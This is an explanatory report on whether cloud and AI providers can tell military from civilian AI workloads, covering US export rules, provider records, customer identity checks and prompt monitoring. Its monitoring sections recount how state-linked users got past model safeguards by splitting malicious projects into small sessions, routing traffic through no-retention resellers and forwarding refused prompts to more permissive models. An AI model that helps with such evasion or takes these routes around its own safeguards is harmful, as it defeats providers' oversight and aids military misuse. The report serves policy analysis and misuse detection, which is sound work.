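# Can cloud providers tell military from civilian AI workloads?

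## The question and the terms it turns on

A cloud provider owns computers in large data centres and rents them to other organisations over a network. The biggest providers, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, also rent out the specialised chips that run most AI. They stand between the makers of those chips and many of the people who use them, and governments and researchers have proposed enforcing rules on AI through them, including rules against military use. A rule against military use works only if someone can tell a military job from a civilian one.

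Suppose an image-recognition model, a program that finds and labels objects in photographs, can label both plants and vehicles. A farm insurer rents a few chips from a cloud provider and runs the model on aerial pictures of fields to count the crops that survived a hailstorm. An army rents the same chips from the same company and runs the same model on aerial pictures of a border region to find vehicles. In both cases the chips combine a grid of numbers that encodes a picture with the model's stored numbers, and output a list of labels with positions. The insurer pays a claim based on the list, while the army may use it to send a patrol or fire on one of the positions.

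### What the provider rents out

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the most basic kind of cloud service, the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. Platform as a service adds ready-made tools for building programs. With software as a service, the customer only sends requests to a finished program, such as a hosted AI model. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concentrate on services that let the customer decide what the hardware does. They prefer the term "compute provider" because it also covers a firm like Meta that supplies computing power mainly to itself.

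A workload is a job that a customer runs on rented machines. The important chips for AI workloads are AI accelerators. An ordinary processor is good at following long and varied chains of instructions, whereas an accelerator does many multiplications and additions at once, and a modern AI model needs little else. The accelerator does the same arithmetic whether the numbers represent maize or trucks. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of accelerators, connected by fast networks so that many can work on one job.

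An AI model consists largely of such numbers, called parameters, and developers find good values for them by training. In each training step for the image model, the chips run a picture through the model to get a guess (the forward pass), and a formula measures how far the guess is from the correct label. The chips then work backwards through the model to find which small change to each parameter would reduce the error (the backward pass), and they adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. In symbols, the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter and η is the step size. Training repeats this step over very many pictures.

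Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips do only the forward pass, and the parameters don't change. In the example, both the insurer and the army are running inference. If the army had first trained the model on several thousand labelled pictures of tanks to make it better at recognising them, that would have been a small amount of further training, which engineers call fine-tuning. Heim and colleagues put fine-tuning in a separate stage, "enhancement", between the main training run and deployment.

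A workload's type is whether it is training or inference, and its size is how many chips it occupies and how many operations it performs. Both are facts about the computation, whereas its purpose depends on who acts on the output outside the data centre, and to do what. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can establish type and size from non-confidential information that they largely hold already, but that they cannot learn finer details, such as which data went into a training run, without access to the customer's code and data. The insurer and the army run the same type of workload, perhaps on the same number of chips for the same number of hours, so a provider that has correctly identified inference still has to determine its purpose.

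### End use and end user

Export law has long distinguished an item's end use, the purpose it serves, from its end user, the person or body that finally uses it. Regulators need both terms because dual-use goods suit both civilian and military purposes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between AI's civilian and military applications as unusually small. Its list of military systems includes Defense Llama, a version of Meta's general-purpose Llama model that Scale AI adapted for command and targeting work.

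The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Their main military provision is section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It requires exporters to get a licence to send certain listed goods to Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela if they know that the goods will go, even in part, to a military end use in one of those countries or to one of their military end users. For Belarus and Russia, the same test applies to everything subject to US export law, including goods that otherwise need no licence. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for the first five countries, and its policy for Belarus and Russia is to refuse, except for some food and medicine.

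In this section, *military end use* means building the item into a military item, or using it in a way that "supports or contributes to" developing, making, installing, running, servicing or repairing one. Military items are those on the US Munitions List, the government's catalogue of arms, and in some related export categories. The definition depends on how the item is used, regardless of who the customer is.

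A *military end user* is a type of customer. The term covers the national armed services, the national guard and national police, most government intelligence and reconnaissance organisations, and anyone else, including a private company, whose work is meant to support military end uses. An army or air force is a military end user whatever it uses the goods for.

If the farm insurer and the army were both in listed countries and had bought listed chips from an American seller, the insurer would fall under neither definition, and the army would be a military end user. Whether the army's search for vehicles is also a military end use is less clear, because that depends on a link to a particular military item. If the positions guide an armed drone, the chips clearly support the drone's operation. If analysts only draw up a map, a lawyer could argue it either way. BIS's questions and answers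 for exporters, *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use*, explain "supports or contributes to" as direct facilitation and give installation, inspection and test equipment as examples.

That phrase dates from 2020. Until then, a military end use under section 744.21 meant incorporation into a military item, and servers in data centers are seldom built into weapons. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, a separate rule, still defines military end use narrowly, as incorporation into a military item or into a commodity designed for using, developing, producing or deploying one. "Military end use" therefore has two meanings within the same US regulations.

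The same questions and answers include several cases that meet only one of the two definitions. The payroll case below illustrates the bureau's general answer on armed services, and the other cases follow the bureau's own examples.

| Case | Military end use? | Military end user? |
|---|---|---|
| An air force buys a listed computer to run its payroll | No | Yes |
| A factory makes civil and military aircraft parts and buys equipment for the civil side | No | Yes |
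| A distributor sells laptops to the public and to soldiers, and the exporter knows that it will pass this batch on for a military end use | Yes | No |
| A systems integrator puts mass-market equipment into many systems, one of them a data centre for a military customer | Only if the exporter knows that this sale supports a military item | Not on these facts alone |

The factory example shows that knowing what goods are for is not always enough. BIS sets no minimum share of military work. If the specific buyer develops, produces, maintains or uses any military items, the exporter needs a licence even after proving beyond doubt that the goods are for civil aircraft. Proof of exclusively civil use can help when officials decide whether to grant the licence. In the distributor's case, knowing the buyer is not enough. The distributor does not count as an end user because it passes the goods on,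 so only the activity at the end of the supply chain brings the sale under the rule.

Many real customers are harder to classify than these. A military hospital may or may not belong to the armed services, and BIS tells exporters to look at its actual relationship to them and at the patients it treats. If a university department does civil research but another department works for the army, the exporter has to weigh what it knows about both the civil department and the university as a whole. "Knowledge" legally includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts.

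The customer test is also partly an activity test, because "military end user" includes anyone whose work supports military end uses. A private repair shop, for example, can become a military end user through the work it does. BIS's proposed rule *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would separate the two tests. The armed forces, together with mercenaries and others who fight as they do, would remain military end users. Firms that only support military end uses would move to a new category, "military-support end users", with a narrower licence requirement. In June 2026, BIS still used the earlier definitions in its website summary of section 744.21.

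Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is stricter and narrower than section 744.21. A *military-intelligence end user* is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or the national guard. BIS's examples include Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian spy agencies come under section 744.21 instead. A *military-intelligence end use* is the development, production, operation, upkeep or incorporation of listed military items in support of a military-intelligence end user. The definition of the end use therefore depends on the end user, whereas section 744.21 defines the end user partly by the end use. The restriction applies to every item under US export law, and covers China, Russia and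 several other states.

### Where the question comes up

Export control has the most law behind it, but that law is about goods that move, and a customer who logs in to a data centre from abroad receives no chip. BIS has narrowed this gap in steps. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that selling advanced chips to an IaaS company may require a licence if the seller knows that the company will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and that the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A data centre may also need a licence to use chips it already owns for such work, because the regulations treat a change of end use or end user as a transfer.

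Later measures depend less on what the computing is used for. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in one of the embargoed countries or Macau, wherever the company operates. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to chips for AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The rule is formally an end-use control, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the prohibited use as supplying computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in those same places. The rule therefore applies equally to a Chinese farm insurer and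 a Chinese arms maker. Purpose still matters in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China, which keeps conditions on non-military use and also requires the buyer to screen remote users.

The second setting is a provider's own terms of service. A company can forbid uses that the law allows, define those uses as it likes, and suspend customers who break the terms. But it is also bound by its promises to customers. Heim and colleagues note that providers do not open customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the machines working or the law compels them. A company enforcing its own rule usually has no such legal compulsion, so it may have to judge a customer's purpose with less information than a government would have.

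States could also make agreements with each other about military AI, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how armed forces design, test or field such systems. They report that talks at the United Nations and at REAIM, a series of intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, have struggled even to agree on definitions. They propose singling out systems that need machine learning to function and that contribute to decisions on lethal force, a test that depends on what a system is used for. States could instead limit the size of training runs, regardless of who carries them out or why, and an inspector would then need evidence only of a computation's type and size. Under a ban on AI for targeting, the inspector would have to establish what a computation was for, and the provider holding the records might answer to the government under inspection.

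## What a provider can see, from rented machines to a hosted model

A provider's records depend on how much of the work the customer hands over. Suppose the farm insurer and the army could each buy the same image-labelling job at any of four levels of service.

At the lowest level, the customer rents a whole physical computer and installs all the software, including the operating system. The provider owns the building, the power supply and the network switches, and can restart the machine remotely. One level up, the customer rents a virtual machine. The provider runs a hypervisor, a program that gives each customer what behaves like a separate computer and handles its disk and network traffic. On a managed training platform, the customer supplies a software image (a packaged copy of the programs to run), specifies where the data is and chooses a number of accelerators. The platform starts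 the job, restarts it after faults and collects its logs. At the top level, the hosted model, the customer only sends requests, called prompts, and receives outputs.

| Level of service | What the provider ordinarily sees | What it ordinarily does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines rented bare | Account and payment details; type and number of accelerators and hours of use; how the machines connect to each other; volume and destination of network traffic; power draw | The operating system, programs, data and models; most readings from inside the accelerators |
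| Virtual machines | All of the above, plus disk size and disk traffic, and the starting software image if it came from the provider's catalogue | What the customer installs and runs afterwards |
| Managed training platform | All of the above, plus the job's software image, start and end times, the place and size of the stored data, accelerator readings and error logs | What the data depicts and what the finished model is for |
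| Hosted model | Account and payment details; the time, number and length of requests; the prompts, attached files and outputs | What the customer does with an output; work done on other systems; the people behind a reseller |

A provider could often see more than it ordinarily does. It could copy the memory of an unprotected virtual machine through the hypervisor, or open files that a customer has stored unencrypted, but contracts and privacy policies prohibit this.

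At the first three levels, the provider sees almost the same thing from the insurer and the army. The account names differ, and the addresses the results are sent to may differ too. At the fourth level, the provider can also see that the insurer asks the model about hail damage to maize, while the army asks it to find vehicles near a border crossing.

Some of these records are also easier to falsify than others. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of the information about who they are, such as names, billing addresses and network locations. They can disguise patterns in power use and network traffic by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down. The count of accelerators and hours is very hard to alter because the provider meters them, but it shows only how large a job is.

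### Four roles for the provider

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud providers four standing roles, much as governments already require airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Their proposal went further than President Biden's Executive Order 14110, then in force, which told the US Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

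As a securer, the provider protects buildings, machines and networks to prevent the theft of models and the disruption of services that others depend on. Heim and colleagues think the usual measures probably suffice against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores data on who used how much computing power, which officials can request after an incident. Record keeping requires no active checking.

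As a verifier, the provider confirms who the customer is and checks whether the pattern of use matches what the customer declared. For instance, a customer might claim to be training several small models when it is training one large model that falls under a reporting rule. If the use and the declaration don't match, the provider asks for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual transfer. As an enforcer, the provider slows, suspends or ends a customer's access, or withholds machines until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because a provider may have to cut off a customer based on police intelligence, and a violation that the provider finds itself may lead only to a fine.

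Providers already keep records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection, according to a sample of privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers by Heim and colleagues. The scheme relies on these records, and Heim and colleagues expect a provider to be able to use them to work out a workload's type and size.

For the type, the order itself is a first clue. An order for tens of thousands of accelerators on a very fast shared network points to large-scale training, and readings from the chips can sharpen the guess, with error rates that a later section takes up. The size, counted in operations, is the product

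C = N × t × p × u

where N is the number of accelerators, t the time in seconds, p the most operations one accelerator can do per second, and u the share of that peak it actually reaches. Billing records supply the first three. A provider that doesn't know u can set it to 1 and get an upper limit. A customer that rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, can have done at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a quarter of the 10^25 above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so the provider can rule out a reportable training run on those machines without opening a file.

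A provider cannot rule out that the customer did the rest of the work elsewhere. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates provider records as evidence that regulators could use today, but points out that they cover one provider at a time and leave out an organisation's own computers.

The proposal is also limited for military use because it was designed for the largest AI models. Its first step is to ignore the great majority of workloads as too small to matter, which would include the army's vehicle search. Providers also can't enforce rules as precisely as a rule on end use would need. Heim and colleagues found that providers can readily expel a customer, but can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore expel the army, but without that access it could not stop the vehicle search while letting the army's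 payroll run.

### How monitoring of prompts works

A company that hosts a model has the text itself. Developers such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs the Claude models, search that text in several ways.

The fastest check is an automatic classifier, a program trained on examples of allowed and forbidden text. It scores each prompt or output, and the system blocks the exchange or flags it for staff if the score is above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also stops more legitimate work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such filter blocking a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute, and this combination led staff to investigate.

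Classifiers do worse where the same knowledge has both civilian and military uses. Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, stating mainly therapeutic aims. Anthropic's filter, built to keep novices away from known biological weapons, let most of the work through. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such fields. It has since added filters for weapons engineering, which it expects to be imperfect for the same reason (*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, 2026).

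Staff therefore also review whole accounts. Much of the activity that OpenAI investigates is translating text, fixing code or building a website, which could be innocent or not depending on context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that investigators look for patterns of behaviour over time to avoid disrupting ordinary users. This matters most when users break a project into harmless-looking pieces. When one Iranian user asked Claude directly for help with plainly malicious software, Claude refused nine times out of ten. Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user later spread the work over smaller sessions. An investigator who reads the sessions together, alongside the registration email, payment details and network addresses, can see the whole project.

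Aggregate analysis intrudes less on users' privacy. A model writes a short summary of each conversation without names, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only descriptions of groups too large for any one person to stand out. A company can learn this way that its customers ask a lot about drones, but not which customer is building one. To find military users, it has to give up some of that anonymity. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which a search by institution alone would also have flagged.

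### What gave state users away

The clearest military case that Anthropic published in September 2026 concerned software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. The user built about 16 modules with Claude and took them through 12 versions. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and midway through the project the user changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The purpose was plain from the text, while account metadata, together with content that the safeguards had flagged, linked the user to Chinese research institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

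In another case, Anthropic could establish the purpose of the work but could not tie the account to a particular organisation. A user who claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages, in Chinese, for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the PLA Navy. The documents were better evidence than the stated identity, which was misleading.

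OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Some two weeks later the user asked for help wording a status report on the same campaign. The status report named a hashtag, which investigators found on several public platforms, posted by accounts created in late October. Another prompt mentioned a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details. OpenAI had already tied a site with that exact name as its logo to a Chinese influence network, which Meta had earlier attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI therefore made the attribution by matching private prompts to public traces, and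 it would have had nothing to match if the user had never mentioned the campaign by name.

A provider can also link accounts through something as simple as an email address. In a 2025 case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and the email address behind at least one of them had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. Other accounts seemed linked to Chinese government bodies and asked for proposals for social media monitoring systems. OpenAI thought these users were individuals acting on their own, so a provider that correctly links a user to a ministry may still not know whether the ministry ordered the work.

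A Russian drone project shows how much more the provider of a hosted model can see than a company that rents out machines. The group behind the project used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It also rented a machine with a graphics processor elsewhere to train an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, with "enemy" and "friendly" classes. Anthropic could read the drone code and the coordinates in Donetsk. With ordinary access, the machine's provider would have had a record of one small training job. Checks on the customer might not have helped much, because Anthropic judged the group to be freelancers who did both civilian and military work, and eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary jobs.

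These reports show that content can expose a military purpose, sometimes in great detail, but not how often it does. The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel, so there is no count of military users who went unnoticed or of accounts that investigators wrongly banned. The published cases also lean towards careless users, since people who paste internal reports into a foreign company's chatbot are easier to find.

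### Where the view ends

Customers can limit what a provider sees without leaving that provider. Confidential computing, which a later section explains, keeps data encrypted even while the chip is processing it, so the provider can still meter the accelerators but can't read the memory. Some customers of hosted models have contracts under which the company keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. An automatic filter can still act on a request as it passes through, but an investigator has no records to review later.

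The chikungunya application reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many with links to civilian or military institutes in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through US machines and hid the content by using a service with a no-retention contract. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and its customers kept reaching Claude through partner companies that retain nothing. The operator had also programmed the platform to send other companies' more permissive models any prompts that Claude would refuse.

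Large providers run government clouds, which are separate data centres or regions for public bodies. Only vetted staff may work there, and access rules can keep the company's ordinary monitoring teams out. The provider knows the customer is a government, and often which department, but may have no practical way to learn what a given job is for. Some clouds for classified work have no internet connection, and usage data and prompts need never reach the company's own offices. This limited visibility was central to several disputes between providers and military customers, which a later section describes.

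Past that point, the customer runs everything itself. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write much of a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local machines with local models. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work, but the system kept running. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi also went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. The reports that exposed it mentioned locally installed copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download.

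Downloadable models are good enough to help with some military tasks. Anthropic tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on simulated versions of such tasks. Its code for dropping a payload from a drone onto a stationary target got within five metres on 83% of flights. Its code for flying a drone into a parked car hit on 15% of launches, against 80% for Claude Opus 5. Its median error in locating where a photograph was taken was 385 kilometres, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5's. An army can download such a model and run it on its own computers, where no provider sees anything. If it runs the model on rented machines, the provider sees a count of accelerators and hours, as in the first row of the table.

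### The privacy objection

Providers could be allowed to inspect more of what they host, but most of it belongs to customers with no military work to hide. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers rent the same machines as the army, and a search for military work would expose their patients, clients and sources. Even technical measurements carry some risk, since Heim and colleagues accept that certain kinds of metadata could reveal details of a customer's data. Foreign customers have a further worry, because a US court or agency may be able to demand whatever a US provider reads. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for US companies to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies.

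Prompts can be just as sensitive, and users don't always know who holds them. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude, including an engineer's live passwords from several large Chinese companies. Another request came from someone probably affiliated with the PLA, who wanted surveillance footage of one person analysed. Anthropic saw it because Moonshot had broken its customers' confidence.

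Heim and colleagues respond to the objection by asking for less information. Under their scheme, providers do not inspect customers' code or data, and they concentrate on the few customers with very large jobs. Regulators get summary figures on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. The scheme protects most customers well because it does not try to determine what a computation is for.

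Anthropic makes a bolder case for hosted models, arguing that if classifiers can't determine intent, a company that offers expert-level biology must know who its users are and keep enough data to notice misuse. It should also reserve the strongest capabilities for approved users. This is easier to defend than a general right to read customers' data, because users of a hosted model already send their text to the company and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. But honest users still have to trust a private firm with a growing store of their work, which thieves and governments will also want.

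The argument doesn't carry over well to rented machines, where reading customers' code and data would be a new intrusion. Staff would also have to infer a workload's purpose from code and numbers, without prompts. The army could avoid inspection by encrypting its data or buying its own computers, while the hospitals would still be inspected.

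## Checking who the customer is

A cloud provider can find out who its customers are without reading their data. Laws against money laundering have long required banks to establish a client's identity before opening an account and to keep checking while the account is open, a routine called "know your customer" or KYC. Cloud providers have asked for much less. Respondents to a 2021 US government consultation on the subject said that providers collected no uniform set of data and normally required an email address and a payment method, according to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

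### A check from start to finish

Suppose the army that wants to find vehicles applies through a mapping company in Singapore, which asks an American provider for 1,000 accelerators. The most detailed written procedure for such a request is the customer identification programme that BIS proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers of US providers. Its text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

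To establish the customer's identity, the provider first collects the company's name and any trading names, its main place of business, the country under whose law it exists, its means of payment, an email address and a phone number. It also records where the company will use the service from, and logs the network address and time of each access. It then checks these details against documents or other records until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. If it can't, it may refuse the account, restrict it or watch it more closely. These checks settle the question of military use only if the customer is itself an army or another plainly military body, and in the mapping company's case they show only that the company exists and pays its bills.

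The provider then looks for the customer's beneficial owners, which the proposal defined as individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. Five shareholders with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out who controls the company in practice. A state arms company may have managers but no individual owner. If the mapping company's owner is a serving colonel, the provider has good reason to ask more questions, but it learns little if the owner is an accountant in Singapore.

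A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of ownership. The 2024 proposal would not have required providers to identify it, but since 2023 US chip rules have depended on where it has its headquarters. If the mapping company belongs to a holding company in Hong Kong, which belongs to another in Shenzhen, US law treats the customer as Chinese. The provider can use this to determine which rules apply, but not what the maps are for.

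Only a question about purpose addresses military use directly, and the 2024 list of required details did not include one. Providers can still ask, and even an answer they cannot verify is useful because they can compare it with later use. An order for 1,000 accelerators to draw tourist maps would justify further checks, and a lie gives the provider grounds to end the contract. But a well-prepared customer will give an answer that fits its order. The torpedo-defence designer whom Anthropic judged to be linked to a Chinese manufacturer had claimed to work in the US defence sector.

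Screening customers against government lists lets a provider rely on investigations others have already done. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, universities and institutes that exporters need a licence to supply, and another list names some military end users. A match is the best evidence of military ties in the customer check, although BIS also puts companies on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to the military. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence, because the list of military end users is incomplete by design and a company founded last month will not be on any list. In September 2025 BIS extended its lists to the affiliates of listed companies, so that those companies could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through companies they owned. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

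Checks made when a customer signs up go out of date. Under the 2024 proposal, customers would have had to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and providers would have had to re-verify their records periodically. Providers can also use access logs. If the mapping company's staff always sign in from a city where it claims to have no office, the provider can ask why, though a careful customer will hide its location by routing its traffic through Singapore.

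Finally, providers would have kept the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and would have told the government about foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. Officials can learn more about a customer's purpose from a report than the provider knew, because they may have other information, such as that the mapping company's only client is a military survey office. In that case, officials know of the military link from their own intelligence, and the provider's record shows them how much computing the army got.

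### Renting as a gap in export law

The January 2024 proposal came out of concern about hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 called for its identity checks on foreign customers, and Executive Order 14110 called for its reports on AI training. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports. The legal basis for identity checks appears to survive, because a later executive order still cites Order 13984 among the steps taken against cyberattacks. BIS never issued a final rule on either requirement.

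Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* proposed licences for data centres that run the most powerful models, and a legal duty, modelled on banking, to know the customers who use them. Respondents to BIS were more divided. Most expected a burden on providers, and some thought competent hackers would get past any identity check. Others warned that a related power to cut off foreign customers would send business to providers outside the United States.

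Export law had a larger gap. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not legally receive an advanced chip could therefore rent access to one in another country.

The May 2025 policy statement from BIS covers part of this activity, depending on what the model is for. It applies to American people and companies, as well as to sales of chips and changes in the use of chips already abroad. Those people and companies may need a licence to provide any support, contract or service that they know may assist in training a model for a party based in China or another embargoed country, if they also know that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The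 activities in the statement all concern training. It does not mention inference, such as an army renting chips to run a finished model that finds vehicles.

Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, another law firm's analysis, interprets the statement as preparation for cases against companies that were aware of a high probability of forbidden use. BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, according to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS may also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company has broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this could happen to companies that did not know what their customer was doing. A foreign provider therefore has reason to turn away doubtful customers, even if it cannot establish what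 they want.

### The 2026 rules

The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China comes closest of all the US measures to the full check described above. It concerns chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an applicant must supply to have a licence considered case by case instead of under a presumption of refusal. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military end use or end user and that no military end user will get remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's KYC procedures and list every intended remote user that is located in, or has an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

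If the buyer rents the chips out, the conditions also cover what its customers train on them. Neither the buyer nor its customers may pass the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a military end user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions make sense because an army can use a model without having the chips that trained it, but compliance is hard to check because a trained model is a set of files that anyone can copy.

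The scheme requires independent evidence only about the chips. A US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples and confirm their speed and memory bandwidth. The scheme relies on the companies involved for information about who will use the chips. The Chinese data centre reports this to the American exporter, which passes it on to BIS, and BIS can check it by any method it deems appropriate.

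The rule also treats branches of the same company differently. A Shanghai firm's application for H200s can be reviewed case by case, but an application from its Malaysian subsidiary still faces a presumption of refusal.

Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad had already found a gap in the export rules. BIS first required licences for sales to them in November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, absorbed that requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in its guidance of 31 May 2026, but let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had. It is unclear how many chips went to such subsidiaries in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia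 AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

All of this still concerned who received the hardware. Congress took up the renting of hardware in the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled items. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22, after which it needed the Senate's approval. BIS went ahead under existing law.

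BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to or for an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS calls this an end-use control, although it is triggered by the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power supplied.

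"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = (operations per second ÷ 10^12) × bit length

A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly an H200, has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The threshold is therefore equivalent to 750 such chips, and the mapping company's 1,000 chips would total 16 million TPP.

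The threshold limits how many chips a customer can access at once, but not for how long. A customer with 700 of these chips, totaling 11.2 million TPP, would stay below it. Running at full speed for a year, the chips would do about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Real jobs run well below full speed, but a patient customer could still train a large model without exceeding the TPP threshold.

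Operators can't avoid the rule just by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources and work as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for the affected customers separate from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

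The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre abroad later begins serving such customers above the threshold, the party making the change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are open to challenge.

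The rule depends on the customer's purpose in only one place, an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the models that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS exempts them because it does not think they pose the same threat. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer's computation is for, which the rest of the rule does not require. An online retailer that rents 2,000 accelerators for recommendations could use some of them for other work when demand is low, and its identity documents would not show this.

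### Getting past the check

A shell company has no real business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts. If the army sets one up, the provider may receive genuine registration documents, the name of a real director and a payment that clears. The army controls the company through a private understanding with the director that appears in no register. The 2024 proposal's "substantial control" test would legally cover this arrangement, but a provider could apply it only after discovering the understanding.

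Using an American front man would have made evading the checks easier still. The proposal exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all "U.S. persons", a term that includes citizens, lawful permanent residents and any company registered in the United States. Providers would have had to use reasonable diligence to confirm that status, but after that the proposal required no further checks on, for example, a Delaware company with a cooperative American owner.

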